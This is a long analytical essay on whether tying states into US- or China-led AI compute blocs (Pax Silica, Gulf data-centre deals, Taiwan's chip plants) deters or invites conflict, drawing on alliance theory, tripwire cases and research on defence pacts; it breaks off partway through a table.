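# Does tying partner states into one AI compute bloc raise or lower the risk of conflict?

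## What an AI compute bloc is and how it ties host states to a supplier

An AI compute bloc is a group of states that rely on one supplier's AI technology and accept that supplier's conditions for access to it. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is the lower part of what officials and companies call the AI stack, with cloud software, models and applications above it. The supplier is the state whose firms and export rules control the stack, chiefly the United States or China. A host state is a partner with the supplier's data centres, chips or chip plants on its territory.

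Scholars have argued for decades about whether tying partner states through treaties, garrisons and arms sales keeps the peace. Compute ties raise the same question, and they can have several effects at once. A supplier whose companies have put billions of dollars of machinery into a partner country has a reason to protect that country, and the supplier's enemies have a reason to attack it. The partner may feel safer, or it may worry that the supplier will cut off the service. A rival power left outside may start its own bloc.

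No state owns the whole AI supply chain. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, identifies more than fifty points in the chip supply chain where a single region holds over 65 per cent of the world market. American companies design the leading AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced processors, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits. China refines almost 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. So the United States depends on some of its partners almost as much as they depend on it. Washington can still set the terms partly because its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology anywhere in the world.

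### Three kinds of tie

The ties inside a bloc differ in what the supplier can do with them once they exist, and how quickly.

Licensed chips are the loosest tie between a host state and its supplier. An American company that wants to sell its best AI chips abroad needs, for many destinations, an export licence from the US Commerce Department. The licence covers a particular buyer and quantity and sets conditions, above all against passing the chips on to Chinese users. Once the chips are running in the host's own building, Washington has no ordinary way of switching them off. It can refuse the next licence and stop the manufacturer from providing repairs and software updates, but these measures take time to hurt the host. The Elcano Royal Institute puts the American lead over China in AI chips at between six and eighteen months, and a partner that lost its supply would start to fall behind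 over a similar period. Receiving a licence also doesn't make a country a member of the bloc. In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

Data centres that foreign firms run on the host's soil tie both sides more tightly. The host controls the land, the power supply and the police, while a company such as Microsoft or Oracle controls the machines, the software and who may log in. That company must obey American law wherever it operates, so the US government can order it to turn away a customer or stop the service. The host can in turn seize the building, but without the operator's engineers and updates the machines inside would soon be worth much less. This is the only one of the three ties that puts the supplier's own property and staff inside the host's borders, where an enemy can reach them,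 as Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf have shown.

With remote access, a ministry or company in the host state sends requests over the internet to a model that runs elsewhere, often in the United States, and pays by use. The supplier can end this access within hours and for one country at a time, as allies learned in June 2026 when a US order cut them off from two frontier models, the most capable then available. The host can't seize a data center in response, because remote access puts none on its soil. Its protection, if it has any, is models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A government that has a copy can keep using it if it also has chips to run it on.

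Most arrangements mix the three. A host may buy chips under licence for its own national company, lease nearby land to an American cloud provider and use American models on both. The three still carry different risks. Remote access lets the supplier cut a partner off fastest, but it puts no data centre on the partner's territory for enemies to attack. A hosted data centre takes longer to withdraw and gives enemies a target they can locate much more easily.

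### The American-led arrangements in December 2026

The American bloc's political framework is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, its founding text of about a page and a half, the signatories aim to reduce "excessive dependencies", work together along the whole supply chain from minerals to models, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not name China. Access matters most to a host state, and the signatories promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack".

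Seven states signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. Ten of them joined at one summit in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on the EU's behalf. Other counts are slightly higher or lower, depending on how they treat the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan, whose factories the whole bloc depends on, is not a formal signatory but endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about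 Pax Silica*.

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which requires less of them than the Declaration does. The signatories favour light regulation and private investment, and they plan to "expand access to AI compute" and look for ways to export "our AI stack" together. A country can sign the statement without signing the Declaration. By August the State Department had nonetheless drafted a letter telling these 35 countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*.

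The third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is newer and goes further. Ten governments signed it on 15 November 2026: the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree that two classes of asset need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft would give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. Five proposed working groups are meant to put this into practice, including one on security and resilience and another on "safe harbours" and supply-chain hubs. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical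 AI technologies* (2026), Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, calls the idea "Collaborative Sovereignty". The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) is less enthusiastic, pointing out that the signatories have neither a common list of controlled technologies nor a binding joint export regime against China.

Alongside this diplomacy, the United States promotes sales of American AI through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers, and the US government backs the ones it selects with financing and diplomatic help. It is unclear how the programme fits with Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that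 the Commerce Department's guidance of March 2026 does not mention Pax Silica.

Two of the largest hosted projects are in the Gulf, and both predate the export order and the Pax Silica texts. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and Emirati governments announced a joint AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to operate much of it. Its first big tenant is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, whose partners planned to switch on 200 megawatts in 2026. In return, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to prevent chips from being diverted to third countries, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

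Saudi Arabia works through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain and Nvidia announced plans in May 2025 for up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years. The Commerce Department did not authorise chip purchases until November 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that both meet security and reporting requirements. A rack of 72 such chips draws a little over 130 kilowatts, so 35,000 of them need about 65 megawatts before cooling, a few per cent at most of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity. American operators there get their own licences, so G42's share understates the total. The number of licensed chips is a better guide to Washington's commitment than the planned capacity.

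A state is part of a compute bloc if it depends on the bloc's supplier, which is evidently different from signing a declaration. Kazakhstan and El Salvador had joined Pax Silica by the June summit, while Saudi Arabia had not.

### Which commitments bind, and whom

None of the Pax Silica texts creates a legal duty to supply anyone. In them, signatories "seek", "intend", "support" and "endeavor". Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes a statement to EU governments in which the European Commission called the original Declaration "not legally binding" and said that joining would not affect the EU's own export controls. For Europe's access to advanced chips, the Commission looked instead to an EU–US joint statement of August 2025, and it still wanted Washington to confirm that no export restrictions would apply.

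Marco Perugini, a legal commentator, thinks this understates the matter. In Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), he argues that leaving becomes hard even without a legal obligation to stay. Governments that pay into the proposed $250 million Pax Silica fund will find it awkward to stop. US-designed training programmes will spread standards that suppliers then have to meet. States outside the bloc may also look like less reliable partners when chips are scarce.

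His point about money is the weakest for now. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into the fund, but according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), public records do not establish that Congress has appropriated the money or that anyone has spent it. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, who broadly supports the initiative, concedes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it has produced few tangible results. The point about scarcity is harder to dismiss. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes "allies", who help build the stack, from "clients", who buy from it on American terms, and expects allies to come first in a disruption. If that is right, a government has a reason to stay in good standing even though no text obliges it to, and that reason gets stronger as its economy relies more on the stack.

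The binding rules come mainly from American law. An export licence binds the company that sells the chips and restricts the buyer, and the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke it. Contracts between cloud companies and their customers are also binding, unless a government order overrides them. The host state and the companies therefore owe most of the enforceable obligations to Washington, and a host that meets every security condition still has no legal claim to next year's chips.

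These texts also contain no promise of defence. The Declaration and the AI Opportunity statement do not mention armed attack. In the passages that Times of Oman quotes, the closest the San Francisco signatories come is the line that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which commits nobody to fight. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, by contrast, treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all of them.

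Some members have American defence promises that predate the bloc and are separate from it. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines have bilateral or regional treaties with the United States, and most of the European signatories belong to NATO. India, Singapore, Israel and the Emirates have no mutual defence treaty with Washington. Qatar's position is in between. In an executive order of October 2025, Trump said the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security, but a later president could withdraw that promise by signing another order. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke model, with a common declaration and separate bilateral agreements around it. Japan owes the Emirates nothing if someone bombs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and any duty or interest linking the two comes through Washington.

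### The alliance dilemma

Political scientist Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) gives the standard account of how allies worry about one another. Each ally fears both abandonment, where its partner withdraws support when it is needed, and entrapment, where it is dragged into a conflict over a partner's interests that it does not share. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. A state that fears abandonment can strengthen its commitment and back its ally in a dispute, but the ally, confident of help, may then take more risks and bring the state closer to a war it never wanted. A state that fears entrapment can keep its commitment vague or hold back in a crisis, but its ally may then doubt it and look for another patron. Which fear is stronger depends largely on which ally needs the other more. Snyder also argued that firmness that reassures an ally may either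 deter an adversary or convince it that the alliance is preparing to attack.

A compute bloc reproduces this dilemma without the treaty. For a host, abandonment now includes losing chips or models, which a supplier can cut off without using military force. The host can lower that risk by dropping Chinese equipment and adopting American security rules, but this means taking a side in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The supplier can reassure the host by letting its companies build a five-gigawatt campus there, but it then has property to defend in regional quarrels that have nothing to do with AI. Later writers distinguish entrapment from a milder danger they call entanglement, in which the commitment itself can pull a partner into a war even when its ally has behaved sensibly.

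### Four measures of conflict risk

"Does it raise the risk of conflict?" hides several questions, and people who disagree about blocs are often answering different ones. Four quantities need separate treatment:

- The chance of war between the supplier states, above all between the United States and China.
- The chance that someone attacks a host state, whether or not the suppliers fight each other.
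- The frequency of lesser disputes. Scholars call these militarized disputes: threats, displays or uses of force between states, most of which never become wars.
- How far a war spreads once it has begun, meaning how many additional states come under attack or join in.

These four can move in opposite directions. American data centres might make a large invasion of a host less likely but make the buildings themselves attractive targets for a limited missile strike. A supplier's protection could prevent a big war but embolden the host in small border incidents. Even the first and last of the four can move in opposite directions, in ways that change the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that without a bloc the yearly chance of war between the suppliers is 1 per cent and such a war would involve three states. The expected number of states entering that war is then 0.03 a year. If a bloc halves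 the chance of war but means that ten states would be involved, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year even though war is less likely.

The four also differ in how much evidence there is about them. Militarized disputes are common enough for statistics. Wars between great powers are so rare that the evidence has to come from theory, near misses and a handful of historical cases, and estimates deserve less trust. Attacks on states that host foreign AI data centres have hardly any history before 2026.

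Suppliers also do not choose partners at random, which complicates all four. The relevant comparison is between host states and the same states without the compute tie. Washington builds and licenses where it already has friends, bases or oil interests, and several of those friends are in dangerous regions. If hosts are attacked more often than other states, the cause may be the data centres or the region, and a raw count of attacks cannot show which.

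## How a supplier's stake in a host can deter an attack

The argument that compute ties deter attacks starts with the machines American companies install in a host country. If an enemy overran the host, the companies would lose the machines and the United States would lose the computing power, so Washington has a new reason to defend the host. A potential attacker can foresee an American response and so holds back.

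Gulf governments seem to have counted on something like this. Shortly before the war with Iran began in February 2026, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. But Semafor called the argument untested and noted that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had arguably won their recent American security commitments through traditional lobbying rather than investment pledges.

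The supplier's stake may be too small to deter an attack. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. Carnegie expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on clusters in 2026. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts Amazon's planned AI hub in Riyadh at $5.3 billion, less than 1 per cent of that. Losing it would hurt Amazon but would barely slow American AI. The largest Gulf campuses could matter more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* counts them among America's consequential strategic assets if companies build them as announced, but most of that capacity is still only planned.

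### When the stake is large enough

A made-up example helps show what deterrence requires. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a successful attack on a host and lose 4 to the host's own defences. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the supplier responds, and a response would make it lose another 20, so its expected loss from a response is 4. The attack is worth 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, so a calculating attacker goes ahead.

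Now an American company builds a data centre in the host, and the attacker raises its estimate of the chance of a response to 40 per cent. The expected loss from a response doubles to 8, so the attack is worth −2 and the attacker holds off. But if destroying the data centre is itself worth 5 to the attacker, because it would hurt the supplier's economy or armed forces, the attack is worth 3. The attacker then goes ahead, with more to gain than before the company built the data centre.

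Let G be the attacker's gain, D the harm the host's defences would do to the attacker, p the chance that the supplier responds, R the harm that response would do to the attacker, and V the extra value of destroying the supplier's assets. An attack is worthwhile when G + V is greater than D + p × R. A data centre adds V to the attacker's gain and raises p, so it makes an attack less attractive only if the rise in p, multiplied by R, is greater than V. In the example, the rise in p multiplied by R is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and V is 5, so the data centre makes an attack more attractive.

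Making an attack less attractive doesn't always stop it. If V were 3, the attack would be worth 1, half of what it was worth before the data centre, and the attacker would still go ahead. In the example, an attacker that doesn't care about the data centre gives up once the chance of a response passes 30 per cent, but one that values destroying it at 5 gives up only above 55 per cent.

The calculation also changes with the kind of attack. Unlike an invasion, a drone raid on the data centre wins no territory, but it also avoids a fight with the host's whole army, costs little and gives the supplier a weaker reason to go to war. If the damage is worth 5 to the attacker, the raid costs 1 and the chance of the same response is 15 per cent, the raid is worth 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. An attacker may therefore go ahead with it even where the data centre has deterred an invasion.

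A supplier's stake also stops deterring an attacker once the two are at war, because p can hardly rise any further while V stays the same. The United States was already at war with Iran when Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, the strikes let Tehran punish important American companies and threaten further attacks. They are therefore poor evidence about whether a data centre can deter a country at peace with the supplier.

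In the sum, p is the attacker's estimate, which can be wrong. A supplier that fully intends to fight but cannot convince the attacker of this will fail to prevent the war.

### Sunk costs, tied hands and private money

The standard account of how states make such intentions believable comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1997), whose *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot get back, for instance by mobilising troops. The spending does not make fighting more worthwhile later, but a government that did not care about the dispute would be unlikely to spend the money. A state ties its hands when it does something that causes it little harm unless an enemy challenges it, but leaves it much worse off if it then backs down. A public promise has this effect if voters punish leaders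 who break their word.

A privately owned data centre is a poor example of a sunk cost for Washington, because companies paid for it. Amazon and Microsoft build abroad to make a profit, and they would have much the same commercial reasons to do so under a president who had privately decided to abandon the host. A costly signal works only if an indifferent government would be unlikely to send it, and an indifferent government can let companies invest without spending anything itself. Washington's own contribution is smaller. It issues export licences, accepts some risk that chips leak to China, and spends diplomatic effort on the deals.

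The data centre comes closer to tying hands. It costs the US government almost nothing in peacetime, but if an invader captured it, the United States would lose something it could have kept by fighting. The commitment is weak, though. The loss would fall first on a company and its customers, while the president decides whether to fight. And if the attacker has already destroyed the data centre, going to war can't save the machines, so the only motives left are reputation and revenge.

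Real signals often combine more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising an army costs the state money whether or not war comes, and also raises its chance of winning if war does come. A data centre lacks the second effect, because it does not help the host's army stop an invasion.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two types of costly signal that suit a data centre better than either of Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed costs that a state commits to paying later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are costs already paid that the state can partly recover if it carries out its threat. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so an operator has to keep reinvesting, and an enemy can see whether it does. The operator earns back its original outlay only if the host survives, so a supplier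 that defended the host successfully would recover some of the money for its companies.

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each participant learned of one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. This is only suggestive, because generals estimating an American response know far more about the United States than these participants knew about Country X. If it carries over, a small data centre would do little to deter an attack on its host unless the attacker also believed that American companies would get their money back if the United States fought for the host.

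Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands over sinking costs, even though it locks them in and makes war more likely. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in the introduction to *Untied Hands* (2025) that they do the opposite. He thinks governments fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they fear being disbelieved, so they would rather spend money and keep an exit open. He finds that every alliance since 1945 includes flexible language that lets members stay out of an ally's war. Compute deals fit this pattern because they let Washington commit a great deal of other people's money without promising to respond to an armed attack. An adversary that has noticed this will see them as weaker evidence that Washington would defend the host.

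### The garrison in West Berlin

A tripwire is a presence too weak to stop an attack but meant to ensure that the supplier responds to one. The classic example is the Western garrison in West Berlin, an enclave surrounded by communist East Germany. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in 1966 what 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and he thought their deaths would force the American government to keep fighting. In the terms above, the garrison added almost nothing to D but raised p close to certainty.

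Reiter and Poast (2021) conclude in *The Truth About Tripwires* that the Western garrison in West Berlin deterred no Soviet attack because nobody planned one. The absence of an invasion had long looked like proof that the garrison worked. Using archives opened since Schelling wrote, they found that Stalin did not intend to invade the city in 1948 and that Khrushchev did not in the 1950s or early 1960s. East German and Soviet officials discussed how to stop people leaving for the West, how to win Western recognition and whether to close the routes into the city, but not invasion, even as a contingency.

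That goes a little further than the documents allow. Soviet leaders might have left invasion off the agenda because the garrison had ruled it out years before, and records of their discussions can't exclude this. But the archives do remove the best-known example of a tripwire stopping an attack that someone wanted to make. They also suggest that American leaders did not trust the mechanism. According to Reiter's chapter *Tripwire Force Deployments* (2025), American leaders saw during the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961 that soldiers' deaths might drag the country into a war over the city, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely.

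South Korea is the more useful case, because the number of American troops there changed. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many Americans were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans were left. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, insisting that it be quick so that the Americans would not "have time to come to their senses". Some historians think he had simply concluded that Washington would not fight for Korea. Reiter and Poast reply that he worried about American intervention right up to the attack, which would be odd if he had ruled it out.

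The United States did intervene, within days. Deterrence still failed, because Stalin expected the war to be over before intervention could matter. Reiter and Poast call this the lure of the fait accompli. An attacker that takes its objective quickly leaves the defender with the harder job of taking it back, and may hope the defender won't try. They conclude that troops deter when there are enough of them to slow the attacker down. They don't claim that the American withdrawal caused the Korean War by itself. Still, the case weakens the argument for relying on data centres to deter an attack, because they cannot slow an invading army.

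Tripwires also depend on how voters react. Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave, in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), described an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read pairs of scenarios where one country attacked another. The presence of American troops in the victim country, whether a few thousand or tens of thousands, raised support for intervening by about three percentage points, and a treaty with the victim raised it by about five. Expectations about the war mattered much more. Support was about 15 points lower if the operation would probably fail than if it would almost certainly succeed, and about 17 points lower if respondents expected more than 10,000 American casualties instead of several hundred.

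The troops in those scenarios had not been attacked, although an attack on them is what is supposed to set off the tripwire. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, therefore ran two experiments in which the troops had been attacked. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for America's reputation. There is some historical support for this modest effect. Reiter and Poast note that attacks on two American destroyers had killed 126 Americans by late October 1941, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

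Slack disputes this in his dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), arguing that even a small force makes it hard for the defender to back down, through a nationalism that he takes to work in every country. He may be right about soldiers, but a data centre employs few people, many of them locals or foreign contractors, and a strike at night might kill nobody. If voters are moved by anger over dead compatriots, the loss of a server hall should move them less.

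### Whether data centres do the work of bases

In *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Kody McKinley, a former US special operations soldier, argues that "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases". He says that as the United States cuts troops and closes or merges sites in the Middle East, American-backed data centres are taking over quiet work that bases once did. His main example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion stake in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, which came with a board seat and security assurances and pushed G42 to drop its ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

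This is good evidence that data centres bring influence, as bases do, but it is no evidence that they protect anyone. McKinley mostly doesn't claim that they do. He points out that the arrangements are not treaties and warns that the same facilities are targets.

In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin expect compute to bind Washington to the Gulf much as oil did, whatever American strategy documents say about the region's declining importance. If compute is like oil, the history of oil gives some idea of what a host can expect. When Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, the United States had no treaty obligation to defend it but still led a coalition of several hundred thousand troops to drive the Iraqis out. When drones and missiles hit Saudi Aramco's oil plants in 2019 and stopped about half of Saudi production, Washington blamed Iran, tightened sanctions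 and sent air defences and some troops, but did not strike back. The Saudis owned those plants, and an attack on American property might have brought a stronger reply. Even so, the American interest in Gulf oil was enough to justify a war to reverse a conquest, but not a war over a raid.

Bases differ from data centres mainly in having soldiers who can fight and, often, air defences that cover the surrounding area, so a base raises D as well as p. Amazon's data centres have backup power and several internet connections, but AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, notes that their physical security is designed mainly to keep out intruders, not drones. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, asks whether Gulf states have put data centres under the air defences that protect their refineries or are treating them as commercial real estate. A host that put its data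 centres under those defences would make them harder to attack, but it would be relying on its own missiles.

Partners seem to look for the same combination. In an article summarised in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg argue that a protector's capability reassures allies, as does its resolve. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found in *Being There* that American strength on an ally's own territory deters better than strength nearby, but they too measured military capabilities, not investment.

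The comparison is also hard to test in the Gulf, because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia hosted American forces long before they had American AI projects. A data centre can't add much deterrence where an attacker already expects an American response. It could add most in a host with no American base or defence treaty, but there it would have to deter an attack almost by itself.

### Taiwan's chip plants, shield or prize

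In Taiwan, the United States is the one that depends on its partner. The most valuable machinery belongs to a Taiwanese company, TSMC, and the United States has a stake in it because American AI companies can't get enough advanced chips anywhere else. A cloud company that lost a data centre in the Gulf could build another, but without TSMC it would struggle to fill it with chips. If a stake can deter an attack at all, it should do so in Taiwan. A stake could also change Beijing's estimate of whether the United States would fight, because Washington ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has mostly been vague about what it would do.

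The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" for this idea in the early 2000s. It combines two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that the United States needs the plants too much to let them be captured or destroyed, so it would intervene, which raises p. The second is that China needs them too. Chinese factories build phones, cars and computers around Taiwanese chips, and a war that stopped the supply would damage China's economy, so China has more to lose by attacking even if the United States stays out.

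Critics answer that the plants make Taiwan worth more to an invader. In 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. But seizing the plants would probably gain China little. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the same year that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on a constant flow of materials, spare parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML's most advanced machines need continual service from the manufacturer. In 2021 two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself, so that an invader would gain nothing from them.

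Destruction is the more serious worry because it does not require China to run the plants. The proposal by McKinney and Harris has the same weakness, since wrecking the plants would keep them from Beijing but also harm the American AI industry in a way a hostile power might want. American export controls make this worse by barring Chinese companies from the best AI chips. As more of TSMC's leading output goes to American AI companies and less to Chinese ones, China loses less if the plants stop, and the relative damage to the United States grows. The controls therefore weaken the half of the shield that rested on Chinese dependence and increase V.

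The United States is trying to depend less on Taiwan. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. That September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips America needs be made in the United States, which Taiwan's government rejected. Taiwanese critics fear that Taiwan will lose its shield as the factories move. They are right that a United States with its own supply would lose less if Taiwan fell, which lowers p. But an attacker would also do less harm to the United States by destroying the plants still in Taiwan, which lowers V.

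Whether moving production out of Taiwan makes an attack more or less attractive depends on how large V is compared with the deterrent effect of the stake. In the invented example, the stake adds 4 to the expected cost of a response. If moving production halves both that 4 and V, then with V at 5 the value of attacking falls from 3 to 2.5, so relocation helps slightly. With V at 1, the value rises from −1 to 0.5, so an attack that had been deterred becomes worthwhile. By this reasoning, the Arizona plants make Taiwan safer if Beijing mainly wants to hurt American AI, but less safe if the stake is what holds Beijing back.

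Both groups may be overrating chips. The Chinese Communist Party claimed Taiwan for decades before the island made an advanced processor, and it did not invade during that time. If G consists mostly of what unification means to China's leaders, the plants matter less than other factors, including Taiwan's own army. Reiter and Poast judged in 2021 that the army was strong enough to repel an amphibious invasion, so stationing American troops there would add little. That may no longer hold, because China's forces have grown since then. But weapons that can sink an invasion fleet make an attack harder whether TSMC makes its best chips in Taiwan or Arizona.

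## What defence pacts and foreign bases have done to the frequency of conflict

Political scientists have measured how defence pacts and American garrisons affect the frequency of conflict, using records that go back to 1816 for pacts and to the 1950s for troops. Compute ties are too new to measure this way, and pacts and garrisons are the closest parallels anyone has measured.

Most of the pact studies structure their data in the same way. Each row is a directed dyad-year, meaning one possible attacker, one possible target and one year. Iran and Iraq in 1980 take up two rows, one for each direction. For each row, the researchers record whether the possible attacker started a militarized dispute and whether the target had a pact that applied. They then estimate how much the risk differs between targets with and without a pact when distance, relative strength and similar factors are equal.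 They usually use a logit regression, which relates the chance of a yes-or-no event to several factors at once.

Disputes are rare in data on alliances and conflict. *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), by the political scientist Brett Benson, uses 172,196 rows covering 1816 to 2000. Benson estimated that a target without an alliance had a 0.63 per cent chance of facing a dispute in a given row. A pact that cut this risk by a fifth would prevent about one dispute in every 800 rows, so small choices about what to include can change the result.

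### The dispute over defence pacts

Early studies mostly treated alliances as a single category, and their results contradicted one another. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds sorted treaties by what their members promised. Members of a defensive pact promise to help a partner that is attacked. Members of an offensive pact also promise to fight a state that has not attacked them, and members of a neutrality pact promise to stay out of each other's wars. Leeds found that from 1816 to 1944, states were less likely to start a dispute with a target that had a defensive pact. They were more likely to start one if they had an offensive or neutrality pact themselves, presumably because they expected help or at least no interference.

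Jesse Johnson and Leeds then extended the record to 2001 in *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011). According to Rice University's *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), they found that states with defence pacts were 20 per cent less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. Leeds applied this finding to Georgia, which was hoping to join NATO. She thought membership would make war between Georgia and Russia less likely, though some analysts feared it would encourage Georgia to provoke Russia.

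Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Alliances Really Deter*. They tested the "steps to war" theory, in which a new pact alarms a rival, the rival reacts, and each reaction brings war closer. Using ten-year windows, they noted whether a state formed a pact in the fifth year and compared the amount of conflict before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, new pacts were associated with more disputes and more wars between 1816 and 1945, and with fewer disputes but no fewer wars between 1945 and 2000.

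Comparing a state with itself before and after it signs a pact controls for constant dangers, such as a hostile neighbourhood. But states often sign pacts when danger is rising. Britain and Poland signed theirs on 25 August 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland. In a before-and-after comparison, the war follows the pact, although Germany had been preparing the invasion for months. The ten-year window also covers only a pact's first few years, which for NATO means the early 1950s.

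Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding survived many of their critics' changes to the research design. They argued that one change that did make a difference might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but not a test of deterrence. They also acknowledged that the two theories can both be partly right. A pact could alarm a rival in the years after the signing and still restrain it for decades.

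James Morrow's *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017) uses a formal model to work out when pacts should provoke and when they should deter. It concludes that studies on both sides of the debate had included cases that cannot help decide the question. When Morrow re-analysed both sets of data without those cases, he found suggestive evidence that pacts deter where the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only where they have none. One possible reason is that old enemies already know they are enemies, so they mainly learn from a pact that an attack would meet stronger resistance. Between states with no quarrel, a pact may be the first sign of hostility.

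### Which promises deter

Benson thought the existing categories were flawed because researchers had filed treaties with different conditions for using force together as offensive pacts. In one, from 1832, Britain and France agreed to use force if the Netherlands did not withdraw its troops from Belgium, so the Dutch could avoid a fight by leaving. In another, the 1939 Pact of Steel, Germany and Italy promised to support each other in any war, whatever the target did. Benson therefore re-sorted the treaties by whether members wanted to change the status quo or preserve it, and by what would oblige them to fight.

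| What the members promise | Share of commitments, 1816–2000 | Change in the yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| To support a partner that wants to change the status quo, whatever the circumstances | 10% | +249% that the partner starts one |
| To use force if a target rejects a specific demand | 6% | No clear change |
| To defend a partner, with no requirement that the enemy attack first | 20% | +25% that the partner faces one |
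| To defend a partner if an enemy attacks it | 44% | −18% that the partner faces one |
| To defend a partner, but with room to stay out | 20% | No clear change |

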